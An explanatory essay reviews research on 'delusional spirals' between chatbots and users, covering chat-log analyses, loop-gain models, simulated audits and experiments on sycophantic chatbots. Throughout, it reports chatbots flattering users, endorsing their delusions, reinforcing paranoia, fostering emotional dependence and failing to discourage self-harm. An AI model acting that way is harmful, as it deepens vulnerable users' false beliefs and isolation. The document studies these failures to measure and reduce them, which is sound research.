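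This kind of prediction is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger, who proposed the idea in 1969. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Causes come before their effects, so real influence should usually produce this pattern. But a falling barometer also improves predictions of rain without causing it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured common cause could produce their result. They ran no experiment, since it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

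The subject of conversation is a common cause of endorsements by the user and the chatbot. Suppose a user asks for recipes in the afternoon and works on a theory of time travel at night. Both parties endorse delusions only at night, so an endorsement from the chatbot predicts one from the user even if neither affects the other. The user's earlier messages would only partly reveal the subject, because many are questions or brief replies. The chatbot's long replies provide more information about the subject, and this inflates the model's estimate of the chatbot's influence. A manic episode could have a similar effect over several days.

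Labeling errors could also create apparent influence. If the program misses an endorsement by the user but catches the chatbot's agreement with it, the chatbot's message will help predict the user's next one because it reflects what the user had already said.

A more specific problem is that the program read the three preceding messages along with the one it was labelling. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that they can see the future, and the user asks, "What should I do next?" The question alone doesn't endorse the claim, but a program that has just read the claim may flag it. The instructions told the program to use earlier messages only to clear up ambiguity, but the question is ambiguous enough that this might not prevent the error. When the user and chatbot alternate, the three messages before a user's message include the chatbot's last two, which account for 82% of its estimated influence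 on the user. Labelling the users' messages again without any context would show how much of the estimated influence remains.

None of these objections shows that chatbots have no influence on users. Dohnány and colleagues' hypothesis predicts the pattern that Mehta and colleagues found, and it would have counted against the hypothesis if the chatbot's messages had not helped to predict the user's at all. But the rival account could predict the same pattern, so the test is weaker evidence for choosing between them than a reader might infer from the statistic of 2,988.

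### Loop gain in the fitted model

Even if every estimate reflects real influence, the two parties may not amplify each other enough to produce a spiral. Mehta and colleagues do not report a loop gain, but we can calculate one from their estimates. The figures in the rest of this subsection come from that calculation and do not appear in their paper.

Let U be the share of the user's messages that endorse a delusion, and C the share of the chatbot's. If these shares stay constant and the parties take turns, each running total z settles at an average of the source's share divided by (e^λ − 1). Each influence then becomes the "total added" from the table multiplied by that share:

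user's log-odds = −2.98 + 0.92 × C + 3.00 × U

chatbot's log-odds = −2.57 + 1.61 × U + 4.03 × C

In the logs, the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, so this shortcut gives an average self-influence of 4.03 × 0.286 = 1.15, close to the 1.09 that Mehta and colleagues found.

At a fixed point, the shares put into the equations equal the probabilities they produce. With average parameters, this happens only at U = 6.4% and C = 12.2%. This fixed point is stable, and both shares are low, not far above their baselines of 4.8% and 7.1%.

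Near this point, if the user's share rises by one percentage point, the chatbot's share rises by about 0.30 points. If the chatbot's share rises by one point, the user's rises by about 0.07. The gain around the loop is the product of these two effects, about 0.02. Mutual influence therefore increases the effect of a steady outside push by only 2%. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user would lower the user's share from 6.4% to 5.7%.

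The chatbot's influence on itself forms a feedback loop with a gain of about 0.43, which increases the effect of a steady push on the chatbot by about three quarters. The gain is well below 1, the threshold for runaway growth, but this loop is the part of the system closest to that threshold.

People differ, however. Suppose the chatbot's self-influence is one standard deviation above average, with a β of 1.65 instead of 1.25, and everything else is average. The system then becomes bistable:

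| State | Chatbot's messages that endorse a delusion | User's messages that endorse a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 19% | 7% |
| Threshold | 30% | 8% |
| Extreme | 94% | 16% |

In the fitted model's extreme state, the chatbot endorses the delusion in nearly every message, while the user voices it in about one message in six. This state hardly depends on mutual amplification, because the chatbot mostly sustains its own endorsements. If the chatbot had no influence on the user, it would still endorse the delusion in about 92% of its messages, but the user's share would drop from 16% to about 6%.

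The extreme state first appears when the chatbot's self-influence, β, reaches about 1.43, and the calm state disappears at about 1.68. The example above is therefore close to losing its calm state. The confidence interval for the average self-influence extends to 1.44, so the data do not quite rule out an extreme state even for the average user. The result is just as sensitive to the chatbot's baseline. If self-influence is average but the baseline is one standard deviation higher, at 15% of messages instead of 7%, the chatbot endorses delusions in 89% of its messages at the only fixed point. The finding of one calm state therefore describes the average parameters, and many of the 19 people may have been far from average.

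The shortcut also doesn't account for real conversations ending. The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, about seven from each party, and each new conversation starts with every z at zero. Some conversations would end before they settled into any state, though others, including the longest at 5,067 messages, had plenty of time to settle.

Chance also matters, because each message either endorses a delusion or does not, and a 12% share of endorsements is an average over long stretches with none and occasional bursts. In the bistable example, the chatbot's self-influence can easily cross the threshold by accident, since two endorsements in a row are enough. Returning is harder, because once the extreme state is established, it takes about five messages in a row without an endorsement to bring self-influence back below the threshold.

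### What the chatbot's self-influence might be

All of this depends on whether the chatbot's earlier endorsements cause its later ones. A chatbot might also keep endorsing a delusion because the user keeps asking about it. When a user types "go on" for an hour, the program labels none of those messages as endorsements, so the model counts the chatbot's continued endorsements as self-influence. The differences between donors give some support to this alternative explanation. Nearly all the donors whose chatbot is known mostly used GPT-4o, so differences in its self-influence probably have more to do with what people talked about than with the software.

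Users can also select the replies that stay in a log. ChatGPT lets them regenerate a reply they dislike or edit an earlier message, and its export files keep every version. Moore and colleagues used only the branch that the export marked as current. If a user rejected a sceptical reply and regenerated it until the chatbot agreed, the log would make the chatbot's replies look consistent throughout. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

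A separate experiment on the same collection of logs gives a better idea of what earlier endorsements can do. In *DelusionEval*, the replay test described earlier, Moore and colleagues left the first chatbot's endorsements in the context they gave to other models. In the conversations they selected for endorsing delusions, the original chatbots had done so in 85% of their replies. The other models did so at very different rates:

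| Model | Replies endorsing the delusion |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% |

A context full of endorsements is therefore not enough to make a model continue them. GPT-5.4 almost always broke with what the previous chatbot had written, which is the kind of recovery that Mehta and colleagues want developers to test for. Their estimate of self-influence mostly describes GPT-4o and should not be applied to newer models without refitting the equations.

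When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the context, the share of replies in which even GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. But those messages included the user's words as well as the chatbot's, so the increase cannot be attributed only to the chatbot's influence on itself. A more direct test would keep the user's messages and replace the chatbot's endorsements with neutral replies, as Li and colleagues did with conversations about ordinary tasks. If the chatbot then stopped, that would show that its own earlier replies had kept it endorsing the delusion.

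### From voicing to conviction

A delusional spiral is a rise in confidence, which the labels do not measure. In one of the replayed conversations, the user wrote only "Of course", and Gemini 3.1 Pro replied with a map of a multiverse called the Great Weave. The label would be the same whether the user was completely convinced, mildly curious or playing along. In the extreme state calculated above, the user voices the delusion in only 16% of messages, but could still be sure of it and spend most of the conversation asking what to do about it.

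A user could also endorse a theory more often without becoming more confident in it, because a chatbot that keeps returning to the theory gives the user more occasions to repeat it. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may make delusions more serious by increasing both conviction and preoccupation, or how much a person dwells on a belief, though their data bear more directly on preoccupation.

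The yes-or-no labels also treat all endorsements alike, so they would show that Allan Brooks kept endorsing something delusional but not that his claims escalated. Because every influence returns to zero when a new conversation starts, the model cannot represent a belief that grows from one conversation to the next. That assumption fits badly for at least one of the 19 people, who had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality and then pasted the message into one new conversation after another.

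Interviews can recover some of what the logs leave out. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through such spirals. Moore and colleagues report that the accounts of people who also donated logs matched the logs. But people who have stopped believing something may not accurately remember how sure they were in a given week. To estimate how validation affects conviction, researchers would need confidence ratings people gave at the time, along with the messages they were reading.

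## Simulated conversations and experiments with people

An experimenter can test whether one party's message changes the other's next one by altering the message and observing what follows. Researchers can't establish this from chat logs. Some researchers have replaced the user with a language model, and others have had people talk to sycophantic chatbots about politics, quarrels and everyday decisions.

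### Both links, between two models

Dohnány and colleagues published their hypothesis with a simulation that covers both directions of influence. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and another played the chatbot. Every conversation began with the user saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The user's instructions set a level of paranoia, and the chatbot's gave it one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy of the model scored each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. There were 300 conversations of ten turns, ten for each combination of paranoia level and chatbot persona.

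The researchers then measured how well one party's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message, controlling for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each party's own earlier paranoia. The effect was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.

The "user" in the simulation was a language model instructed to act paranoid. The figure of 0.374 therefore describes how GPT-4o-mini continues playing a suspicious employee after reading a suspicious reply, and does not show how far such a reply would change a person's mind. The 0.450 is more informative because the recipient was an actual chatbot, although it was also playing a role. Dohnány and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and accept that it can reveal little about human thinking.

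Even for these two models, the results do not show whether the loop gain was above 1. In the linear model, the gain is the product of the two cross-influences divided by the product of the shares of each party's state that fade at each exchange. If nothing carried over from one exchange to the next, the gain would be 0.374 × 0.450, or about 0.17. If half of each party's paranoia carried over, it would be 0.67, and it would pass 1 if the carry-over were above 59%. The article allows for carry-over in its statistics but does not report its size.

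Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, simulated longer conversations with more varied users. GPT-5-nano read five posts by a Reddit user, then imitated that person for 34 turns in a conversation with GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model. Some of the posters came from forums about paranoia, hallucinations and depersonalisation (feeling detached from oneself), and others from forums about subjects like cooking and engineering. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled posts from the mental health forums. In conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn for the simulated mental health posters and fell by 0.013 per turn for the others. Results were similar with the other two chatbots.

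The rise alone is weak evidence of amplification. A model imitating someone who often writes about feeling unreal may keep returning to the subject whatever the chatbot replies, and the study had no comparison group of simulated users without a chatbot. A second test, in which the researchers gave the chatbot the user's latest score at every turn, is more convincing. The trend with GPT-5 reversed, from a rise of 0.021 to a fall of 0.019. Only the chatbot's prompt had changed, so its replies must have affected the simulated users. But language models readily pick up the tone of any text they are given, and people may be slower to do so.

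### From user to chatbot

A simulated user is less of a problem in tests of how chatbots respond, because the chatbot is real. Most of these tests, known as audits, reach the chatbot through an API, a software connection that bypasses the app's own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this matters by running the same 14 scenarios through both the ChatGPT website and the API. The open-weight model Kimi K2 played the user in scenarios that included vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and amateur science. On the website, research assistants copied messages by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT for 20 turns per conversation. Testing two models both ways produced 56 conversations.

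On the website, GPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved better through the API. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. An estimate of how strongly users influence a chatbot can therefore be out of date within two months, even if the model's name stays the same. The sample was small and the two human graders agreed only moderately, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to grading alone.

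GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often on the website, but GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and less afterwards, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often as the conversation went on. In a feedback model this timing matters more than the totals, because help that tails off is missing when the user needs it most, while help that increases as the user gets worse can slow a spiral.

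In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis and mania, and tried to provoke unsafe replies. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how worrying the chatbot's behaviour was in each conversation, from 1 to 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the safest chatbot, with an average score of 1.02, and it remained the safest when an OpenAI model played the user and judged the replies. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 was the worst. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with psychosis or mania, though some of the rise may reflect more skilful provocation by the simulated user.

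In conversations that had gone wrong, the researchers then found the first reply that scored at least 7, replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one, and had the chatbot respond to both versions. The calmer message led to a much less worrying reply. Unlike correlations in chat logs, this is direct evidence that the user's words affect the chatbot.

In a separate test, they left the user's message alone, replaced the chatbot's worrying reply with a safer one, and let both versions of the conversation continue for five more turns. After the safer reply, later replies were an estimated 0.41 points less worrying, and the difference did not fade significantly. Only a small part of the initial improvement seems to have carried forward, since the original reply had scored at least 7. Mehta and colleagues' estimates from real chat logs show a similar pattern, in which the chatbot responds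 strongly but briefly to the user, and its own endorsements have a more lasting effect. However, the simulated user also read the safer reply and may have helped keep the conversation calm.

Audits with matched controls can identify what in a user's messages causes harmful replies. The 4,200 simulated conversations in *Lost in Delusion* include pairs in which the same person describes the same distress, with or without a delusion. All six models confirmed delusional content in fewer than 6% of replies when the user expressed only distress. The large gap between the open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 therefore appeared only when the user was also deluded. Delusions also made some models up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help. These failures were associated with earlier acceptance of the user's premises, not with sympathy for the user's feelings. A chatbot can apparently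 comfort someone without strengthening the feedback loop, as long as it does not accept the delusion.

Some instructions can weaken this link. Asking the models to assess whether the user was delusional, and then to plan a suitable response, reduced how often they confirmed delusions, whereas asking them to assess the user's distress before replying did not. The weakest models most needed the successful instruction, but it worked least well for them because they were unreliable at assessing whether the user was delusional.

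A newer audit, *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), measured how eight chatbots respond to a user who grows emotionally attached to them. It collected 800 conversations of up to 12 turns, including controls in which the user did not escalate. When the user treated the chatbot as human, bonded with it and depended on it at the same time, six of the eight models encouraged this behavior significantly more than in the controls. Models from the same company behaved similarly, but behavior differed considerably between companies, so training choices probably matter more than model size.

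The audit also gives a reason to distrust small effects in this kind of research. Singh and colleagues had two language models judge every conversation. The judges ranked the chatbots in the same order but reached different conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons between escalating users and controls. In seven of those 10, they disagreed about whether escalation had made the chatbot better or worse. The large differences between chatbots are therefore more trustworthy than the estimated effect of escalation on any one chatbot.

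### From chatbot to user

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 3,285 participants discussed four political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, whereas validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations. This fits Mäs and Flache's earlier finding that like-minded people drive each other to extremes by exchanging arguments, not merely by agreeing.

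The participants also tended to regard the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers warn that people's preference for such chatbots and "blindness" to their sycophancy could create AI echo chambers. But the chatbots that changed attitudes were instructed to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

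Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic replies affect people's views of their own conflicts with others. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict they had read about, then saw a reply that either affirmed what they had done or reflected what most human readers thought. In another, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Across three experiments with 2,405 people, even a single sycophantic interaction made participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship.

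This is good evidence that a chatbot's replies affect conviction, but it does not show that sycophancy raises conviction above where it started. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says the comparison model in the reading experiment was told to be critical but polite. The same difference would appear if criticism made people less sure of themselves and flattery did nothing.

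The measured effect of a sycophantic chatbot may depend on which chatbot it is compared with. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other party in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one.

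The three-week study is also the best available test of whether certainty builds up with repeated use. Participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the sessions, while they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. However, the chatbot kept no history between sessions, and participants could choose among 16 topics, so few may have spent three weeks on one idea. By contrast, Allan Brooks spent 21 days on a single theory with a chatbot that kept adding to it.

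The study did find a slower way sycophancy could matter. People who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family, though they spent no less time with other people. In the feedback models, friends and family provide the outside influence that keeps conviction from growing unchecked. If users consult them less, this influence weakens, even if each conversation with the chatbot leaves certainty unchanged.

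In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a mildly sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The results also suggest how one-sided a chatbot has to be to push them apart. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for a version instructed to be more sycophantic. Across tasks and versions, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence. If that trend holds, a chatbot would start to drive people apart when roughly 80% of its arguments support their leanings. None of the 102 other models they tested was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version, at least in its first reply. Flattery predicted people's choices less well than the balance of arguments did.

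Dohnány and colleagues also cite an experiment with an AI that was not a chatbot. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) had people decide whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy. The participants chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the AI's answers then became more likely to choose "sad" themselves. But this loop runs through training, like the slow loop in the lock-in hypothesis, and the AI influenced different people from those whose answers had trained it.

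### When the chatbot argues back

The largest changes in belief come from chatbots that disagree with the user. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot, instructed to persuade them otherwise, answered their specific points over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

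This chatbot opposes the person's conviction instead of validating it, so in a feedback model the loop dampens a false belief. The person still moves towards the chatbot's position, so the experiment is evidence that a chatbot can change firm convictions, which the feedback hypothesis also requires. For someone who began 80% sure, a fall of one fifth, to 64%, would be a change of 0.81 in log-odds, or 0.27 for each of the three replies. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 per reply, between the 1.2 in the earlier example of a sceptic who received fifty reassurances and the 1.5 in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Those illustrative figures are therefore not absurdly high, at least for long replies full of relevant facts.

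Facts seem to be essential to the chatbot's effect, which disappeared in a follow-up by the same team when the chatbot had to argue without facts and evidence. But in later experiments by Costello and others, with 2,724 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, GPT-4o could increase belief about as well as it could reduce it, depending on its instructions, even though false beliefs have fewer facts to support them.

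Disagreement may also fail with some people. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots instructed to persuade them from a particular political standpoint. Open-minded moderates seemed the most convinced, while some people with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. The second finding comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, and the believers in Costello's study mostly moved the other way. The subject may explain the difference, since a political value is harder to refute with facts than a claim about an event.

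### Which studies close the loop

A study closes the loop if a reply can change the user's view and the changed view can then affect the next reply. Many of these studies do so only between machines, or only for a few minutes:

| Study | User | Can the user's changed view affect the next reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Dohnány and colleagues | Model acting paranoid | Yes, for 10 turns |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Model imitating Reddit users | Yes, for 34 turns |
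| Kirgis and colleagues | Model in a set scenario | Yes, for 20 turns |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Model provoking failures | Yes, for up to 10 turns |
| *Lost in Delusion* | Model with a schedule of rising distress | Partly, for 16 turns |
| Singh and colleagues | Model with orders to escalate | Partly, for up to 12 turns |
| Moore and colleagues, replayed logs | Real messages from the past | No |
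| Cheng and colleagues, written conflicts | Person | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Person | Yes, for 8 rounds |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Person | Yes, for about 3 minutes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Person | Yes within a session, but not between sessions |

Two entries are marked "partly" because the simulated user had to escalate on schedule or despite resistance. Such a user can react to a reply but cannot calm down permanently. In Moore and colleagues' replay test, a model's reply never became part of the next prompt. The test therefore cleanly measures one pass from user to chatbot, but it cannot show whether a better reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

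In the live experiments, people and chatbots could influence each other, and researchers compared the final views of people who had used different chatbots. Differences in those views combine the chatbot's effect on the person with the person's effect on the chatbot. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomly vary individual replies and ask people how sure they were after each one. The 2-4-6 experiment came close, since it recorded people's guesses and confidence as the chatbot responded to them, but only for three rounds.

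### Whether the gain could exceed 1

The data don't show whether the gain exceeds 1 for the people who spiral, but they are evidence against a fast, strong loop in ordinary users. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings made decisions 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat. The gap was 79% as large after talking to the ordinary chatbot and 97% as large after talking to the more sycophantic version (95% confidence interval about 90% to 104%).

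The linear loop gives a rough idea of what a high gain would do. The first two rows below show the users from the earlier example. The last row adds a slower loop, in which the user and chatbot influence each other only slightly but 95% of each one's state carries over to the next exchange. The last two columns give the effect of a steady push on conviction, as a multiple of its effect without a chatbot.

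| Carry-over | Cross-influences | Gain | After 5 exchanges | After 50 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.3 and 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.60 | 21 |
| 95% | 0.06 and 0.06 | 1.44 | 1.01 | 2.0 |

If a person's leaning acts like the steady push, either of the fast loops would have widened the gap by 39% or more within five exchanges, about the length of Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations. Their experiment would easily have detected this. The slow loop has the highest gain of the three, but it would have widened the gap by less than 1% in that time, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. By the fiftieth exchange it would double the effect, which would then keep growing.

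The slow loop is also the more plausible one for a delusion. Costello and colleagues found that a change in belief can last for two months, so it may fade very little between messages. When conviction hardly fades, even weak validation can bring the gain above 1. It is unclear whether an increase in conviction from flattery lasts as long as a decrease from factual argument. Cheng and colleagues measured people's views right after the conversation, as did Conlon and Schwardmann. Certainty stayed flat in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, which suggests that the increase may not last, but participants did not have to return to the same belief.

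All these figures are averages over people recruited from the general population, and the gain can differ between people. If one participant in a hundred had a gain well above 1, the average for 1,500 people would hardly change, particularly after a three-minute chat about savings or fuel costs.

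## Whether the same equations describe two chatbots

Researchers can't ethically push a person into a delusion to measure the loop gain, but they can let two chatbots talk to each other. Models already converse in teams of software agents and in simulations of public opinion. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues note in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) that they also do so on social platforms run entirely by language models. In most of the equations for a user and a chatbot, a second chatbot could take the user's place. If the equations hold for such a pair, two sycophantic models might lead each other to endorse a claim that neither would have endorsed alone.

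Two chatbots amplify each other's beliefs only if each model's messages push the other further than it would otherwise have gone. Ending in firm agreement does not show that this happened. One model may have given in to the other, in which case the shared view is no more extreme than the views they started with. Or both may have moved to a position that their training favours, which each would have reached without the other.

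### Two bots in the Bayesian model

In Chandra and colleagues' model, only the user has a belief, and the bot supports whichever opinion she has just voiced. If two such bots talk, neither has an opinion for the other to validate. The model could apply to them only if each bot had a belief and a rule for updating it.

The most direct way to supply these is to let each bot play both parts. Each voices an opinion in proportion to its belief, receives a supporting reply, and multiplies its odds by 1.5, as the naïve user does. If both bots always flatter and no outside evidence comes in, each bot's first leaning tends to grow until the bot is nearly certain. The two beliefs never affect each other, because a reply depends only on the opinion it answers. Two bots that start at 50% are therefore as likely to finish at opposite extremes as at the same one.

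The beliefs become linked if each bot also counts the arguments it makes itself. This is plausible for a language model, because its own replies stay in its context. If every reply moves both bots' log-odds by the same 0.405 and both start at 50%, their beliefs stay equal. Each exchange contains two replies that count instead of one, so the bots can pass 99% in half as many exchanges as the naïve user. At 60% confidence, the next reply has a 0.6 probability of favouring the claim, so their log-odds rise by 0.08 on average. The average gain increases as they become more confident.

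Outside evidence would restrain two chatbots as it restrains a user, and sycophancy would have to pass the same tipping value before a false belief could reinforce itself. But without a search tool, the chatbots have only what they learned in training, and two copies of one model learned the same things, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. If each copy still treats the other's view as independent, their log-odds double with every exchange, as a user's do when a chatbot mirrors their view and they count it twice.

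### Two bots in the linear and saturating models

The linear loop is simpler for two identical bots, because the same two numbers describe both. Let x and y be their convictions, ρ the share that carries over to the next exchange, and c the influence of one on the other:

new x = ρ × x + c × y

new y = ρ × y + c × x

If both chatbots lean the same way by the same amount, each exchange multiplies the lean by ρ + c. The loop gain, c²/(1 − ρ)², is above 1 exactly when ρ + c is above 1. With ρ = 0.5, a shared lean grows by 10% per exchange if the cross-influence c is 0.6 and shrinks by 10% if c is 0.4. If the chatbots start on opposite sides, each exchange multiplies the difference between them by ρ − c, so a disagreement can fade while a shared lean grows.

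The saturating equations by Baumann and colleagues treat the two speakers as equals, so they apply to two chatbots unchanged. In the log-odds equation by Ghosh and colleagues, the rates r1 and r2 determine the confidence to which a user returns when left alone. For a chatbot, we can interpret this as the confidence it acquired in training. Two identical chatbots that share a view then follow the same equation as a user with a mirroring chatbot.

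Training the bots against a claim makes a runaway harder but does not rule it out. For a claim that the bots would give a 40% chance if left alone, an extreme state first appears at a gain of about 1.68, as it does for the sceptical user. If training has lowered that chance to 10% (r1 = 0.1 and r2 = 0.9), the gain has to reach about 3.13. Training gives less protection for something like Allan Brooks's new mathematics, because he had only just invented it and no model could have learned a position on it in training.

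### The chat-log model with a chatbot in both seats

The equations that Mehta and colleagues fitted to real delusional conversations contain one equation for the user and one for the chatbot. Using the chatbot's equation twice gives a thought experiment, which is not in their paper. The table shows the chance that each message endorses a delusion if every message before it has done so:

| Message | User and chatbot | Two chatbots |
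|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 21% | 21% |
| 3rd | 16% | 41% |
| 4th | 48% | 48% |
| 5th | 29% | 66% |

The user writes the odd-numbered messages in the middle column. Real users in these logs often followed an endorsement with a question or a change of subject, so the conversation could move on. A second chatbot with the fitted parameters is much more likely to continue the theme.

Over a long conversation, suppose both chatbots endorse delusions in a share p of their messages. Each one's log-odds then include 1.61 × p from the other chatbot and 4.03 × p from its own earlier messages:

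log-odds = −2.57 + 5.64 × p

This equation has three fixed points:

| State | Share of messages that endorse a delusion |
|---|---|
| Calm | 15.5% |
| Threshold | 33% |
| Extreme | 94% |

When the chatbot was paired with the average user, the model had only a calm state, in which the chatbot endorsed delusions in about 12% of its messages. With only the chatbot's influence on itself, 4.03 × p, the model also has a single calm state, near 10%. The extreme state appears when the other party's influence adds at least 0.85 to the 4.03, and the fitted value is 1.61, almost twice the minimum. Near the calm state, the gain around the loop between the two chatbots is about 0.20, compared with 0.02 for the chatbot and the average user.

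The calm state disappears if the intercept rises only slightly, from −2.57 to about −2.51, which means that each chatbot endorses a delusion unprompted in 7.5% of its messages instead of 7.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the intercept runs from −2.95 to −2.20, so it is unclear from the data whether the calm state exists. The extreme state is more robust, because it remains even if the intercept or one of the two influence strengths moves to either end of its confidence interval while the other two parameters stay fixed.

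None of this predicts how two chatbots would behave, because the coefficients describe replies to 19 people selected for having had delusional spirals. The clearest problem is the intercept, which sets the unprompted rate. The extreme state would vanish if that rate were below about 4.2%, and chatbots presumably endorse delusions much less often than that in ordinary conversation, such as when two of them discuss a spreadsheet.

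The self-influence of 4.03 may also partly reflect users who kept asking about a theory, and that part would disappear without a user. If that part made up even a fifth of the estimate, the two chatbots would have no extreme state. The figure of 1.61 may not apply to two chatbots either, because it measures how chatbots responded to people, not to another chatbot's long, polished messages.

The estimates mostly describe GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorsed the delusions in Moore and colleagues' replay test, so a pair of GPT-5.4s would need very different coefficients.

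### Where pairs of models settle

Studies of models talking to models give a more direct test. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had two copies of the same model discuss each of 12 statements, from "the earth is flat" to "pizza is better than sushi". They gave each copy a starting opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree), and the copies exchanged three-sentence messages for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both copies for their opinions and left the question out of the later context so that answering it could not affect the discussion. They tested six models and ran 25 discussions for every combination of topic and starting opinions.

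Most pairs' opinions moved quickly towards a single point for each topic, often after one round, and then hardly changed. Copies that started furthest from that point moved most. That point was usually close to the opinion the model gave when it had no assigned role. The two copies' opinions grew closer for every model except Grok 4.1 Fast, where the distance between them stayed about the same.

To explain these movements, Brockers and colleagues fitted an equation in which several forces act on each copy. Leaving out the agreement and anchoring effects, it is:

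change in x = α × (y − x) + β × (t − x)

Here x is one copy's opinion, y is the other's, and t is the trained-in position. The number α measures how strongly y attracts x, and β measures how strongly t does. Both attractions weaken as the discussion goes on. In all six models, the trained-in position explained more of the movement than any other single force. Influence between the copies usually came second, though in GPT-4o mini and Grok its estimated effect tended to be larger than that of the trained-in position. These two models also changed their opinions least, so the relatively large effect of influence between the copies partly reflects how little else moved them.

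This is Friedkin and Johnsen's anchored averaging, except that the anchor is the position training gave the model instead of the opinion each speaker started with. Two copies of a model have the same anchor, unlike two people, whose anchors may be very different, so the copies can end in complete agreement even if they barely influence each other.

The shared anchor is mostly reassuring for plainly false claims. The fitted position on a flat earth was −1.99 for Llama 3.1, −1.96 for Mixtral and −1.05 for Qwen 2.5. Llama sometimes would not adopt a false opinion for the exercise. When asked to write as someone who strongly opposed vaccination, one copy replied that it did not promote such views and then defended vaccines.

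Training can also put a model's anchor in the wrong place. Brockers and colleagues trained copies of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, sorted by opinion. The copy trained on the most dismissive messages was the only model to acquire an anchor on the dismissive side. Two such copies in conversation would pull each other towards misinformation, even if neither were sycophantic.

Some models also tended to agree with any statement the researchers gave them. DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral with its safety training removed, agreed with both a statement and its negation on some topics. In Llama this tendency had about as much effect as the trained-in position, while in GPT-4o mini and Grok its effect was close to zero. In the equation, the tendency acts as a second anchor fixed at +2. Two chatbots with this tendency and no trained-in view of an invented theory would drift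 towards endorsing the theory from any starting point. The chatbot described earlier, which supported a claim whatever the user thought, had the same effect, leaving one stable state and no threshold. However, Brockers and colleagues measured agreement with a survey question, and a model may respond differently to another model's argument.

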